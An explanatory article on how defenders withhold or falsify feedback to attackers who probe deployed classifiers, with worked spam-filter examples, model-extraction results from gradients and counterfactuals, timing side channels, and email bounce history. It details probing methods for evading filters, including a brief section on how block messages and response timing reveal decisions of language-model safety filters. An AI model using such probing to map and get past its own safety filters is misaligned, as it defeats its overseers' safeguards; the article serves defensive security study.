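# Limiting and Falsifying Feedback to Attackers Who Probe Deployed Classifiers

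## Probing a deployed classifier and the defender's choice of reply

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. When it guards a service, the classes that matter are usually "allow" and "block". A spam filter decides which emails reach the inbox, a fraud detector decides which payments go through, and the safety filter around a language model decides which requests get an answer. An attacker who wants a blocked input to get through can use the classifier to find out how, by sending an input, seeing what happens, changing something and sending it again. Each test input is a probe, and any route by which the attacker learns the decision on a probe is a feedback channel.

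The usual response to probing is to build a better classifier. A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and give the attacker less feedback or false feedback. Much of the early work on this approach concerned email, and spam filters are still the easiest example to understand.

### A small spam filter

The two filters that Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, attacked in 2005 both come down to a list of word weights and a threshold. In the more popular kind, the naive Bayes filter, the weight of a word is

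log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

the logarithm of how much more often the word turns up in spam than in legitimate mail. A word eight times as common in spam gets a weight of about +2.1, and a word four times as common in legitimate mail gets about −1.4. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant for how common spam is overall. The total is the message's score. If the score exceeds the threshold, the filter blocks the message.

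Take a toy filter with a threshold of 3, a constant of zero and these weights:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| pills | +3 |
| free | +2 |
| offer | +1 |
| thanks | −1 |
| meeting | −2 |
| any other word | 0 |

A sales pitch containing "free", "pills" and "offer" scores 6, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 4, which is still too high. Adding "thanks" as well lowers it to 3, and the message gets through. The decision boundary separates messages that score 3 or less from those that score more. Lowd and Meek's filters had the same kind of boundary, but with just under 290,000 features instead of five.

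The defender chooses where to set the threshold. A lower threshold stops more spam but also produces more false positives (legitimate messages that the filter blocks).

### The attacker's loop

A spammer cannot see the filter's table of weights but can observe how the filter reacts. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that anyone can open a dummy account on a public webmail system and watch what the filter does with messages sent there.

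Adding one word at a time to the pitch doesn't show the spammer which words help here. The pitch scores 5 with "thanks" and 4 with "meeting", so the spammer sees "blocked" both times and cannot tell either word from a useless one. Lowd and Meek's method first finds a message that the filter only just blocks. The spammer starts from an ordinary message that goes through, removes its words one by one, then adds words from the pitch until the filter blocks it. Adding a single helpful word is then enough to get the message through.

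Suppose the ordinary message contains "thanks" and "meeting" along with words of no weight. The search then runs as follows:

| Probe | Weighted words in the message | Score (hidden from the spammer) | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meeting | −2 | allowed |
| 2 | none | 0 | allowed |
| 3 | pills | 3 | allowed |
| 4 | pills, offer | 4 | blocked |
| 5 | pills, offer (and "lunch") | 4 | blocked |
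| 6 | pills, offer, thanks | 3 | allowed |
| 7 | pills, offer, meeting | 2 | allowed |
| 8 | free, pills, offer, thanks, meeting | 3 | allowed |

Without ever seeing a score, the spammer uses probes 1 to 4 to find the boundary and probes 5 to 7 to test candidate words against it. Probe 8 is the complete pitch, and it reaches the inbox.

Nelson and colleagues note that sending many probes takes resources and arouses suspicion, and that attackers respond by opening several accounts or probing more slowly. Lowd and Meek weigh the number of probes against the payoff. They consider 100,000 probes reasonable for a word list that will carry 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. A defender therefore only needs to make probing take more effort than the attacker's expected gain is worth.

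### What feedback is worth to the attacker

An attack guided by probes is called an active attack. In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback and has to guess. Lowd and Meek tested both kinds against filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and counted how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because many spammers had already padded their mail with random words. Words common in news reports or conversation helped, but the attacker needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best passive method picked words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. The table compares its best results with those of two active attacks, one that collects any words that help and one that searches for the most helpful words. The maximum entropy filter also uses a weighted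 sum, but its training sets the weights to predict the labels as well as possible.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added (probes used) | Maximum entropy: words added (probes used) |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive attack | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, any helpful words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, most helpful words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

These figures show the limit of what a defender can achieve by controlling feedback. A defender who closed every channel would force the spammer back to the attack in the top row. Against the maximum entropy filter, the spammer would then need to add 149 words instead of 9. But the top-row attack still works, and no reply policy can affect it because it doesn't use replies.

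### Evasion and copying

The spammer in the toy example wanted to get one message through, which is called evasion. Another attacker may want the classifier itself, or something that behaves like it. *Securing AI Models* (Lee, 2024) describes the basic method of model extraction, in which the attacker sends queries as an honest user would, collects the responses, and trains a copy on the query-response pairs.

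A copy of the classifier helps an attacker evade it, because the attacker can test variants without sending the defender anything, but evasion doesn't require a copy. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) assigns every possible input a cost, which measures how far it departs from what the attacker wanted to send. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that gets through. The attacker tries to find an allowed input whose cost is at most (1 + ε) times that minimum, for some small ε.

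They prove results for classifiers in which either the allowed inputs or the blocked inputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. When the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, the number of probes needed for evasion grows only polynomially with the number of features. Learning the full boundary of a general convex set can take exponentially many probes. For classifiers that are plain weighted sums, like the toy filter, evasion and copying are equally hard.

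A defender who has made a classifier impractical to copy may therefore have done little to prevent evasion. The spammer in the toy example never learned the weight of "free" and didn't need to. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the theory overstates the attacker's abilities by assuming that any combination of features can serve as a probe and that the attacker sees every reaction clearly. A real spammer has to write emails, and may see the classifier's reactions only in part or with errors. A defender who interferes with feedback is trying to make what the spammer sees less complete or less accurate.

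### Four ways to reply

A defender who suspects probing can remove, coarsen, delay or falsify the feedback. Each option affects the search in the toy example differently.

Removing all feedback stops the search at once, because a spammer who cannot tell the filter's reaction to one probe from its reaction to another never finds the boundary. Removing all of it is hard, though, because the filter has to put each message somewhere, and a spammer who sends probes to their own dummy account can check where each one went.

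Coarsening feedback means giving a less detailed answer, typically the decision without the score. If the toy filter returned scores, the spammer could mail the single word "meeting", read off its score of −2, and skip the search for the boundary. With label-only answers, the spammer has to do that search, and can still get the pitch through afterward but does not learn whether "thanks" or "meeting" counts for more.

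Delay slows the "repeat" part of the loop, but unevenly, because not every probe has to wait for the one before. Lowd and Meek observe that an attacker can test many candidate words at once, so a day's delay may set back the whole batch by only one day. Delay does more if the filter changes in the meantime. Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. The attack with any helpful words cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% for the naive Bayes filter and by almost 100% for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on messages from the attack, both filters blocked slightly more spam than before the attack. Lowd and Meek did not test delay, but a word list that arrives after the retraining is much less useful to the attacker than one that arrives before.

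Stein, Chen and Mangla, engineers at Facebook, make a similar argument from the defender's side in *Facebook Immune System*. They describe abuse as a cycle of four phases: the attack begins, the defender detects it, the defence holds, and the attacker changes the attack to get round it. The defender wants the last two phases to be long, and the defence holds for longer if the attacker is slow to notice it. Facebook therefore let suspected phishers still see their own messages after hiding them from everyone else.

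That example is already partly falsified feedback, since the phisher sees what looks like success. In the toy search, if the defender reports the wrong result for probes 5 and 7, "lunch" seems to help and "meeting" does not. The spammer then adds "thanks" and "lunch" to the pitch, which scores 5, and the filter blocks it. Reporting that block truthfully would expose the deception, but if the defender falsely reported success, the spammer would mail a campaign that nobody receives.

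### From "disinformation" to "fraudulent feedback"

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a general paper on attacks against learning systems, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) at Berkeley set out the idea of lying to the attacker. Their main example was a program that watches a computer network for intrusions. They pointed out that even a bare "Request denied" helps an attacker map which inputs are acceptable. An attacker who knows nothing about the type of decision boundary might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes. The paper makes the standard security assumption that attackers know the algorithm.

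The paper calls the countermeasure "disinformation". The defender alters the data that the adversary sees, to confuse the adversary's estimate of the classifier's state and keep the decision boundary hidden. An attacker who probes is in effect training a model of the classifier, using its answers as training data. The defender corrupts that data, just as people who attack learning systems sometimes corrupt training data to make the resulting classifier useless. The paper also sketches a version in which the defender fakes a gap in the classifier's knowledge as a honeypot, a decoy that leads attackers to reveal themselves.

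Barreno and colleagues called their section on defences speculative and left it to future research to determine whether the techniques work. Their table matching defences to attacks has entries for hiding information and for randomization, but none for disinformation. They listed as an open problem whether one could bound the information a classifier leaks. Such a bound would also limit how accurate an attacker's model of the classifier could become.

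Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gave more concrete advice, at least on limiting feedback. It names two channels that spam fighters were already closing. Bounce messages tell a sender that an email was not delivered, and remote images, which the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server, show the sender that someone has displayed the message. Barreno and colleagues write that "it is impossible to remove all feedback channels", and claim only that limiting them makes more work for the attacker.

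They are more tentative about falsifying feedback than about limiting it, which was already common practice among spam fighters. They suggest that in some settings it may be possible to mislead the attacker with "fraudulent feedback", and they expect a "battle of information" between the two sides. They do not test this. The paper's experiments concern a different threat, attackers who corrupt the mail used to train a spam filter.

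*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey by Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), lists "identifying queries and sending misleading responses" among the promising defences, but adds that nobody had yet proposed a proven defence against evasion. The survey also cites Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. This is a problem for any defence that relies on withholding feedback, because an attacker who finds one channel the defender overlooked can start probing again.

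Huang and colleagues' wording also requires the defender to first identify which inputs are probes, a step the 2006 proposal had not spelled out. They do not warn about the effect on honest users, but a defender will sometimes mistake an ordinary email for a probe and give its sender the misleading response.

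## Channels that reveal a classifier's decisions

A defender who wants to withhold or falsify feedback has to know every route by which it reaches attackers. Some feedback is in the replies the defender chooses to send, some is a by-product, such as the time a reply takes, and some comes from places the defender doesn't control.

A rough way to compare feedback channels is to count bits. If the attacker can tell apart n different reactions to a probe, the probe yields at most log₂ n bits, so "allow" or "block" yields at most one. It yields less when the attacker can guess the answer in advance. If a filter blocks one probe in a hundred, the answer is worth on average

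−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

This is partly why the spammer in the toy example first looked for a message that the filter only just blocked. Almost every reaction is predictable far from the boundary.

Besides the number of bits they reveal, channels differ in speed, in noise, and in whether the defender can see that someone is using them.

### Direct replies

A label-only answer carries at most one bit, whether it is an error page or a refusal message. Small additions raise that limit. SpamBayes, the spam filter that Barreno and colleagues attacked in their 2010 paper, has a third label, "unsure", which raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The extra label also shows the attacker which messages are near the boundary. A payment service that approves a payment or refuses it with one of eight error codes gives up to 3.2 bits, and a score between 0 and 1 with two decimals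 gives up to 6.7 bits.

A filter can also reveal scores without displaying them. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google fought email abuse in the early years of Gmail. Sorting the spam folder by score would have encouraged users to look for legitimate mail in it, but the paper notes that this would also have been very useful to spammers. The toy filter blocks the sales pitch whether the spammer adds "thanks" or "meeting", but in a sorted folder the order of the two versions shows that "meeting" helps more, so the spammer can learn this without searching for the boundary. Taylor and colleagues raise the same concern about putting scores in the headers of messages that users download to another mail program.

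Filters around language models also reveal their decisions directly. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) compares systems that check the user's request, the model's response, or both. When a check flags something, the system normally returns a standard block message, so the attacker learns whether an attempt was blocked. If both checks use the same message, its wording doesn't show which check caused the block, but its timing might, because a system that blocks the request can reply without waiting for the model to write a response.

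An attacker who wants a direct reply must send every probe through the defender's system, so the defender has a chance of noticing. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary could indicate systematic probing. They expected this check to catch only naive attackers, and compared it to detecting port scans (attempts to find a computer's open network connections), which had already become an arms race.

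### Explanations of a decision

Some services also explain their decisions, and an explanation can reveal far more about the classifier than a label does. One common kind of explanation uses the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's output changes as each input feature changes. If the output is a weighted sum of the features, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals all of them.

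In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) measured how much gradients help an attacker copy more complex models. They trained copies of image classifiers on either the classifiers' outputs alone or both the outputs and gradients.

| Classifier copied | Queries with gradients | Queries without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
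| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network, colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

The queries without gradients returned numerical outputs rather than bare labels, so the advantage of gradients over a label-only service is probably even larger. Gradients helped less with larger networks. They cut the number of queries only about tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, and helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. Blurring the explanations by averaging gradients over slightly altered copies of the input made practically no difference to the attacker's success.

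Milli and colleagues also prove that an attacker who sees gradients can recover the hidden units' weights, up to their sign, in a network with one hidden layer of h units. The network divides the input space into regions where the gradient is constant. The attacker moves along a line through the space and uses binary search to find a point where the gradient jumps. The jump gives the weights of one hidden unit, up to their sign. Repeating this for every unit takes on the order of h log h queries, however many features the input has. Without gradients, the number of queries must also grow with the number of features.

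A counterfactual explanation tells the user what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved a smaller loan. Formally, the counterfactual is the closest input that the classifier puts in the other class.

Suppose a fraud detector multiplies the size of a payment (in hundreds of dollars) by 3 and its distance from the cardholder's home (in hundreds of kilometres) by 4, adds the two, and blocks any payment that scores above 10. A payment of $500 made 500 km from home scores 35. The closest allowed payment, measured in a straight line, is $200 at 100 km, which scores exactly 10. The two payments differ by 3 in the first feature and 4 in the second, which match the weights because the shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, and for a weighted sum that direction is proportional to the weights.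 Putting the allowed payment into the formula then gives the threshold, so an attacker who is told the closest allowed payment can copy the whole classifier with one query.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one counterfactual query is enough to copy any weighted-sum classifier if the measure of distance is smooth, as straight-line distance is. Other measures reveal less. If the service instead measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature, the closest allowed input can differ in just one feature, which shows the attacker a point on the boundary but not the boundary's direction. The attacker then needs at most p + 1 explanations for p features. Some services give "robust" counterfactuals, which lie a little beyond the boundary so that small changes don't undo them. These double the number of queries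 needed, because the attacker has to pair each explanation with an ordinary label query.

A counterfactual can also directly help an attacker evade the classifier, because the counterfactual for a blocked input is the closest allowed input. How useful it is depends on whether the service measures closeness the way the attacker would and whether the attacker can produce that input.

Counterfactuals also expose classifiers that are not weighted sums. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, attack decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of tests such as whether feature 2 is above 0.4. The attacker first queries the centre of the input space. If the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), the tree must split feature 2 at 0.4. The attacker cuts the space there and repeats the procedure in each part until no part contains a counterfactual.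 This produces a copy that agrees with the original on every input. The attack took orders of magnitude fewer queries than the earlier exact attack on decision trees, which didn't use counterfactuals but needed the service to identify the branch each input reached. It relies on the strong assumption that the service always finds the closest counterfactual and will search within any region the attacker names.

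Making explanations less exact may do little to protect a classifier from being copied. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, added the counterfactuals to the examples on which they trained a copy, and got close copies from few queries. *DualCF* (2022) reports that with very few queries this method puts the copy's boundary in the wrong place, because the original inputs lie much further from the boundary than their counterfactuals. Its remedy is to ask for the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gives the attacker a nearby point on the other side of the boundary. When Khouna and colleagues reran both attacks, the copies were better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones, apparently because the approximate ones were more varied.

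A defender can close this channel by not explaining decisions, except where the law requires an explanation.

### Response time

A service that returns only labels may still take longer to process some inputs than others. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023) examines YOLOv3, a program that finds objects in images. Its neural network proposes many overlapping boxes around each object, and a second step removes the duplicates. When the network's confidence is higher, more boxes reach the second step, which then takes longer. An attacker can therefore use response time as a substitute for the confidence score that the service doesn't return.

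The attacker can make this signal clearer by tiling each image in a grid. For images of a single object, the correlation between the number of boxes and the time taken by the second step was 0.83. It rose to 0.90 when Biton and colleagues used a seven-by-seven grid. The correlation was only slightly lower when they measured the time over a network connection and subtracted the network delay, which they estimated by sending all-black images.

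They then used timing to hide objects from the detector. The attack makes 20 random variants of an image, times the detector on each, and moves the image toward the variants it processed faster. Across 280 images, it hid objects with noticeably smaller changes than a version of the same attack that used only labels. This shows that timing gives an attacker information beyond the label, but the label-only version was adapted from their own algorithm, so the attack may not beat the best label-only methods. The attack works only on detectors that include the step for removing duplicates.

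Other attacks use only the time a classifier takes to respond. *Timing Black-Box Attacks* describes one against neural networks on small embedded devices, though Biton and colleagues point out that it requires specific hardware and physical access to the device.

Timing can also reveal a single hidden yes-or-no fact. In *User Blocking Considered Harmful?* (2018), a script in a logged-in browser measures how long social media profiles take to load, which reveals whether a profile's owner has blocked the visitor. As with the tiled images, the probe's designer can make it leak more. The difference in loading time was small on Twitter, but the experimenters increased it by filling the profile page with content.

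The obvious defence is to make every reply take as long as the slowest one, but the duplicate-removal step in YOLOv3 can take minutes or even hours in the worst case. Random delays don't always help, and Biton and colleagues estimate that the delays would have to be about as large as the differences they are meant to hide.

Padding fast replies to match slow ones adds less delay when the slow ones are still reasonably fast. *Mirage* (2026) deals with language-model servers that store the processed beginnings of prompts and reuse them. An attacker who gets a fast reply can infer that someone has recently sent the same beginning, though each probe yields at most a few bits. The proposed defence still reuses the stored work but holds back the reply until it looks like a slow one. A safety filter could likewise hold quick refusals until an ordinary answer would have arrived.

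### Changed answers and missing views

A defender can alter a response instead of visibly blocking it. One system in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* sends a flagged response back for a single rewrite and checks it again. If the rewrite passes, the user sees it instead of a block message. An attacker who gets an evasive or unusually bland answer then has to judge whether it was rewritten or is how the model normally answers. Comparing the answers to several versions of the request would make this easier to judge, and the extra time a rewrite takes might also reveal it.

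On social media, the corresponding sign is a post that gets no views or reactions. This is poor evidence of shadowbanning, which is when a platform hides a user's posts without telling the user. In *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023) studied a Reddit community where users can find out whether they are shadowbanned, and treated each post there as a suspicion. Of the 94,173 suspicions they counted over ten years, only 3.4% came from users whom Reddit had shadowbanned. In a survey of 500 such users, the most common reason connected to the effects of a ban was that their posts had received less engagement than they expected.

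More data doesn't necessarily help. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour. When they treated all 556,946 readings as independent, one side of a political dispute appeared to get less reach than the other, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The difference disappeared when they used one value per account. Hourly readings of the same video largely repeat each other, and the side that seemed suppressed had larger accounts, which affects a measure based on views per follower. The study rules out moderate or large suppression in that sample, but not small effects.

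An attacker who reads view counts faces the same difficulty, because checking the count on one post a thousand times still tests only one post. Professional spammers can learn more than the users in these studies did by posting nearly the same thing from many accounts and comparing the results. This uses up accounts, and the spammers still have to wait for people to view the posts, which may never happen.

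### The attacker's own accounts

A spammer can check much more reliably by viewing the message from the recipient's side with a dummy account. Users who suspect a shadowban can similarly look for their own posts from a second account. In a US survey cited by Ibrahim and Girmay, 42% of those who believed they had been shadowbanned said they had checked this way.

The method works wherever a classifier decides what other people see, because the attacker can be one of those people. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers regularly tested whether their messages were delivered and created thousands of accounts. Google tried to stop automated sign-ups with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are easy for people but hard for programs. Spammers passed the puzzles on to people, some of them paid and others unwittingly solving them to get access to other content.

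A test account usually tells an attacker only whether a message got through, and that result is certain only for that account. Taylor and colleagues note that bulk email needs a separate decision for each user, because some people want it and others don't. Google's filter also considered the sender's reputation, so a message that gets through from a new address may be blocked once the spammer has sent a million copies.

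Attackers can use public tests, instead of their own accounts, to find out whether they have been shadowbanned. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) uses methods from a website that checked Twitter accounts from outside, for example by searching for a user's exact name and seeing whether the account appeared. A positive result was reliable because the account really was less visible, but a negative result was not, since Twitter might have had ways of hiding users that the test couldn't detect. In the Reddit community that Suchow and colleagues studied, a bot tells users whether they are shadowbanned and which of their recent posts Reddit has removed, and spammers can use it too.

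### Copies tested offline

Some attackers can get a ready-made copy of the classifier. They can install an open-source spam filter or a publicly available malware scanner and test as many inputs as their computers can handle. With the source code and trained weights, they can also read the scores. Because the tests run on the attacker's own computer, the defender sees only the finished input, not the failed attempts.

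Barreno and colleagues connect this risk to how widely an organisation shares its classifier. An intrusion detector that uses one set of rules everywhere learns about new attacks quickly, but anyone with access to a public copy can check in advance whether an attack will pass at every site. Training a separate detector at each site makes a public copy a less accurate guide to the others, but leaves each detector with less training data. Some systems combine the two approaches, and in 2006 nobody had worked out how much secrecy the combination provides.

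An attacker can also build a copy of the classifier. Barreno and colleagues cite a 2004 attack in which John Graham-Cumming trained a second spam filter on feedback from the first, then searched the second for words that would get spam past the original. The defender could see the probing only while the copy was being trained. Explanations of the classifier's decisions shorten that stage, to a single query for the fraud detector above.

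### Closing one channel at a time

The bits in the table are upper limits, and the other entries are rough comparisons that will vary between services.

| Channel | Information per probe | Speed | Reliability | Can the defender see the probing? | Can the defender close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label or refusal | 1 bit | Immediate | Exact | Yes | Rarely, since honest users need an answer |
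| Score | 6.7 bits at two decimals | Immediate | Exact | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | One number per feature, or a point near the boundary | Immediate | Exact or approximate | Yes | Yes, unless the law requires it |
| Response time | Often a few bits | Immediate, but may need repeats | Noisy | Yes | Only by slowing fast replies |
| Changed answer | Up to 1 bit | Immediate | Uncertain | Yes | Partly |
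| Missing views | Up to 1 bit | Hours or days | Poor | Hard to tell from normal posting | No, if hiding posts is the aim |
| Attacker's receiving account | 1 bit, more if the folder shows an order | Usually minutes | High for that account | Only by linking the accounts | No, if anyone can join |
| Offline copy | The full score, often the weights | As fast as the attacker's computer | Depends on how close the copy is | No | Only before release, or by changing the live classifier |

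A system leaks at least as much per probe as its most informative open channel, however many others the defender has closed. Two channels that carry the same label give only one bit in total, but channels that carry different information can together leak more than either alone, as labels and timing did in Biton and colleagues' attack.

Suppose a mail service shows scores with two decimals, sends a bounce for every blocked message, and lets anyone open an account. Hiding the scores cuts the leak from 6.7 bits per probe to one. Turning off the bounces as well leaves it at one, because the spammer can see the same decision by sending messages to a test account. Opening and checking that account is more work than reading a bounce. The defender's gain from closing a channel is the extra work the attacker must do to use the next best one.

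Attackers may also use a channel that the defender hasn't thought of. A detector that returns only labels hides its confidence scores, but Biton and colleagues recovered part of that information by timing its responses. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that timing attacks can also get round defences that mask gradients, because these attacks never use gradients. Closing a channel late has limited effect, since a spammer who has already trained a copy of the filter on the old feedback can keep using that copy until the live filter changes.

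False feedback is harder to manage than no feedback, because it has to agree with whatever the attacker can see elsewhere. Facebook hides suspected phishers' messages from other users but still shows them to the sender. This fools only a phisher who checks from the account that sent the messages. A phisher with a second account can look for a message there and discover the deception when it is missing.

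## How email closed off bounces and remote images

In 2004 John Graham-Cumming attacked POPFile, a spam filter he had written, and showed how much a spammer could learn from a single feedback channel. POPFile sorts one person's email and learns from it which words suggest spam. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham had argued that such filters would be hard to fool because the most innocent words in someone's mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, differ from person to person. He saw no way for a spammer to discover them.

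Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two attempts to get past POPFile. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message and received no feedback. Only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he also put a remote image in each message, and this time he found words that worked.

Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC report on how Graham-Cumming got spam past the filter POPFile. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. When POPFile let a copy through and the mail program displayed it, the program fetched an image from the sender's server. A sender can give the image in each copy a different address, so each request identifies a copy that got through. Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on the words in the successful copies and ended up with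 a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile.

The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, a post to a programming mailing list, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Neither word would have helped against Peters's own filter, so a spammer would have to repeat the search for every target, which Peters thought would take a lot of work. Graham-Cumming also called the attack impractical. Lowd and Meek's word lists, by contrast, worked on every mailbox behind the same filter.

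A real target would also have given the spammer poorer feedback. A request for the image shows that the message got through and that someone displayed it, but no request could mean either that the filter caught the message or that the recipient ignored it. Graham-Cumming was both sender and recipient in the experiment, and he opened the spam more reliably than most people would.

His remedy was to disable remote images, which he said "eliminates this problem". In the 2006 article he extended the advice to bounces and mail server error codes, and wrote that cutting off all feedback "defeats an active attack trivially". That claim is more convincing for POPFile than for a large webmail service, because a spammer cannot open a test account behind a filter that runs on one person's computer and is trained on that person's mail.

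Even against a personal filter, a spammer who gets no feedback can still guess well. In the same mailing-list thread, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that he had looked at the uncommon words near his email address on public web pages, and that his filter treated about 40% of them as purely legitimate. This method was less effective than the one with images, but it requires no probes, and he considered it practical.

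### What the sender sees when a message fails

Mail servers pass messages to one another in a short scripted exchange. The sending machine gives the sender's address, then the recipient's address, then the message itself. The receiving server answers each step with a three-digit code. Codes starting with 2 mean success, those starting with 4 mean a temporary problem, and those starting with 5 mean a refusal. The server can refuse at any step, including after it has received the whole message. If it answers "250 OK" at the end, it has accepted the message, and the sending machine cannot observe what happens to the message next.

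| What the receiving server does | Code the sending machine gets | What the sender learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the message during the exchange | A code starting with 5, usually with a reason | An ordinary sender gets a bounce from their own mail service |
| Accepts it, then sends a bounce | 250 | The bounce goes to the return address, which may be forged |
| Accepts it and puts it in the spam folder | 250 | Nothing |
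| Accepts it and drops it | 250 | Nothing |
| Accepts it and puts it in the inbox | 250 | Nothing |

The last three outcomes look the same to the sender, so a defender can act on a classifier's decision without revealing it through the mail exchange. The spam folder also lets the recipient find a legitimate message that the filter misjudged.

A refusal during the exchange helps a spammer more than a bounce does. Spammers often forge the return address, so the bounce goes to somebody else. The refusal code, however, goes to the sending machine regardless of the return address. A spammer who controls that machine can read the code at once and match it to the exact wording of the message.

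### When a server may stay silent

Email servers originally had to either deliver a message or report that they couldn't, so a sender who heard nothing could assume the message had arrived. eWeek's *The End of the NDR* traces this rule to a time when connections were unreliable and someone might take a mail link offline to free up the phone line.

*RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for how mail servers exchange messages, keeps the rule but adds exceptions. A server that answers "250 OK" accepts responsibility for the message and must notify the return address if delivery later fails. The notification has an empty return address, and servers must not send notifications to an empty address, so two servers can't bounce error messages back and forth forever.

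The exceptions concern unwanted mail. A site that finds hostile content in a message should, by default, not send a bounce unless it is confident that the bounce will be useful. The standard also permits a server to drop a message without telling anyone, but calls this "extremely dangerous" because senders would lose confidence that email either arrives or comes back. It recommends silent dropping only when there is very high confidence that a message is seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. If confidence is only fairly high, the server should therefore refuse the message or put it in the spam folder.

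The mail standard lets defenders withhold feedback about whether an address exists but forbids them to falsify it. A client can check an address with the VRFY command. A site may disable VRFY for security reasons, but its server must then return code 252, which neither confirms nor denies the address. A server breaks the standard if it answers 250 (address confirmed) for every correctly formed address or 550 ("no such address") for everything.

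Klensin also doubts that disabling VRFY achieves much. A spammer can often get the same information by starting to send a message and seeing whether the server accepts the recipient's address. The IETF's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, the standard's approved successor, makes no breaking changes.

### Why servers sent fewer bounces

The mail standard's security section deals with spammers who are looking for addresses, which is a reason to limit bounces apart from filter probing. The standard doesn't discuss probing. A spammer can send mail to thousands of guessed names at a company and discard every name that produces an error, and the remaining names probably belong to real people. The standard allows a server that receives a long run of invalid recipients to return some errors and then close the connection. It also notes that accepting a message can attract more spam, because acceptance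 suggests that the address is real.

Bounces also caused trouble for people whose addresses spammers had forged. If a spammer sends a million messages with a stranger's address as the sender and a tenth of them bounce, the stranger receives 100,000 failure notices. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) calls these notices "backscatter" and describes a test by Cormack and Lynam of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages. Content-based filters could catch 98% of the spam, but they misclassified nearly all the backscatter, which made up about 1% of the spam. Genuine and misdirected failure notices are both ordinary messages from legitimate mail servers, so a filter can't easily tell them apart by their wording.

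The usual remedy for backscatter is to refuse a message while the sending server is still connected, instead of accepting it and sending a bounce afterward. An internet standard from the IETF recommends this for Sieve, a language for writing mail-sorting rules. Sieve's original "reject" command sent a separate notice, which added to the backscatter reaching innocent people. The revised command refuses the message at the server where possible, and lets the server discard a message silently when a notice would be too risky.

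Refusing messages during the SMTP exchange protects people whose addresses spammers forge, but it gives spammers who probe the filter faster and more reliable feedback. Immediately refusing mail to unknown recipients also helps address harvesters more than silence would. To prevent all three problems, a defender has to accept the message and then quietly file or drop it, so an honest sender doesn't learn that anything went wrong.

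Limiting bounces and remote images reduces feedback to attackers, as Barreno and colleagues noted, but that doesn't mean mail providers adopted the limits to keep their filters secret.

### From blocking images to fetching them automatically

The early limits on remote images were also aimed at address harvesting. In Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in 2004, Microsoft made its mail program Outlook Express block images from anyone outside the user's address book. Atwood, a programmer writing about Graham-Cumming's attack in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, quotes Microsoft's explanation that spammers use invisible images to confirm that an address is active. Microsoft did not mention spam filters in that explanation. Atwood made the connection himself and welcomed the change because it would deny spammers the feedback they needed.

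Google gave a similar reason for usually hiding images in Gmail. De Kloet (2009), in *Now displaying images in messages from your contacts*, explains that spammers could use images and links to verify an address. The July 2009 post announced that Gmail would now show images from anyone the user had emailed at least twice, if the message passed a check that it came from the sender's domain. A spammer writing to a stranger still got no image request unless the stranger chose to display the images. A link can also carry a code that identifies the recipient, so a click could still verify the address when images were blocked.

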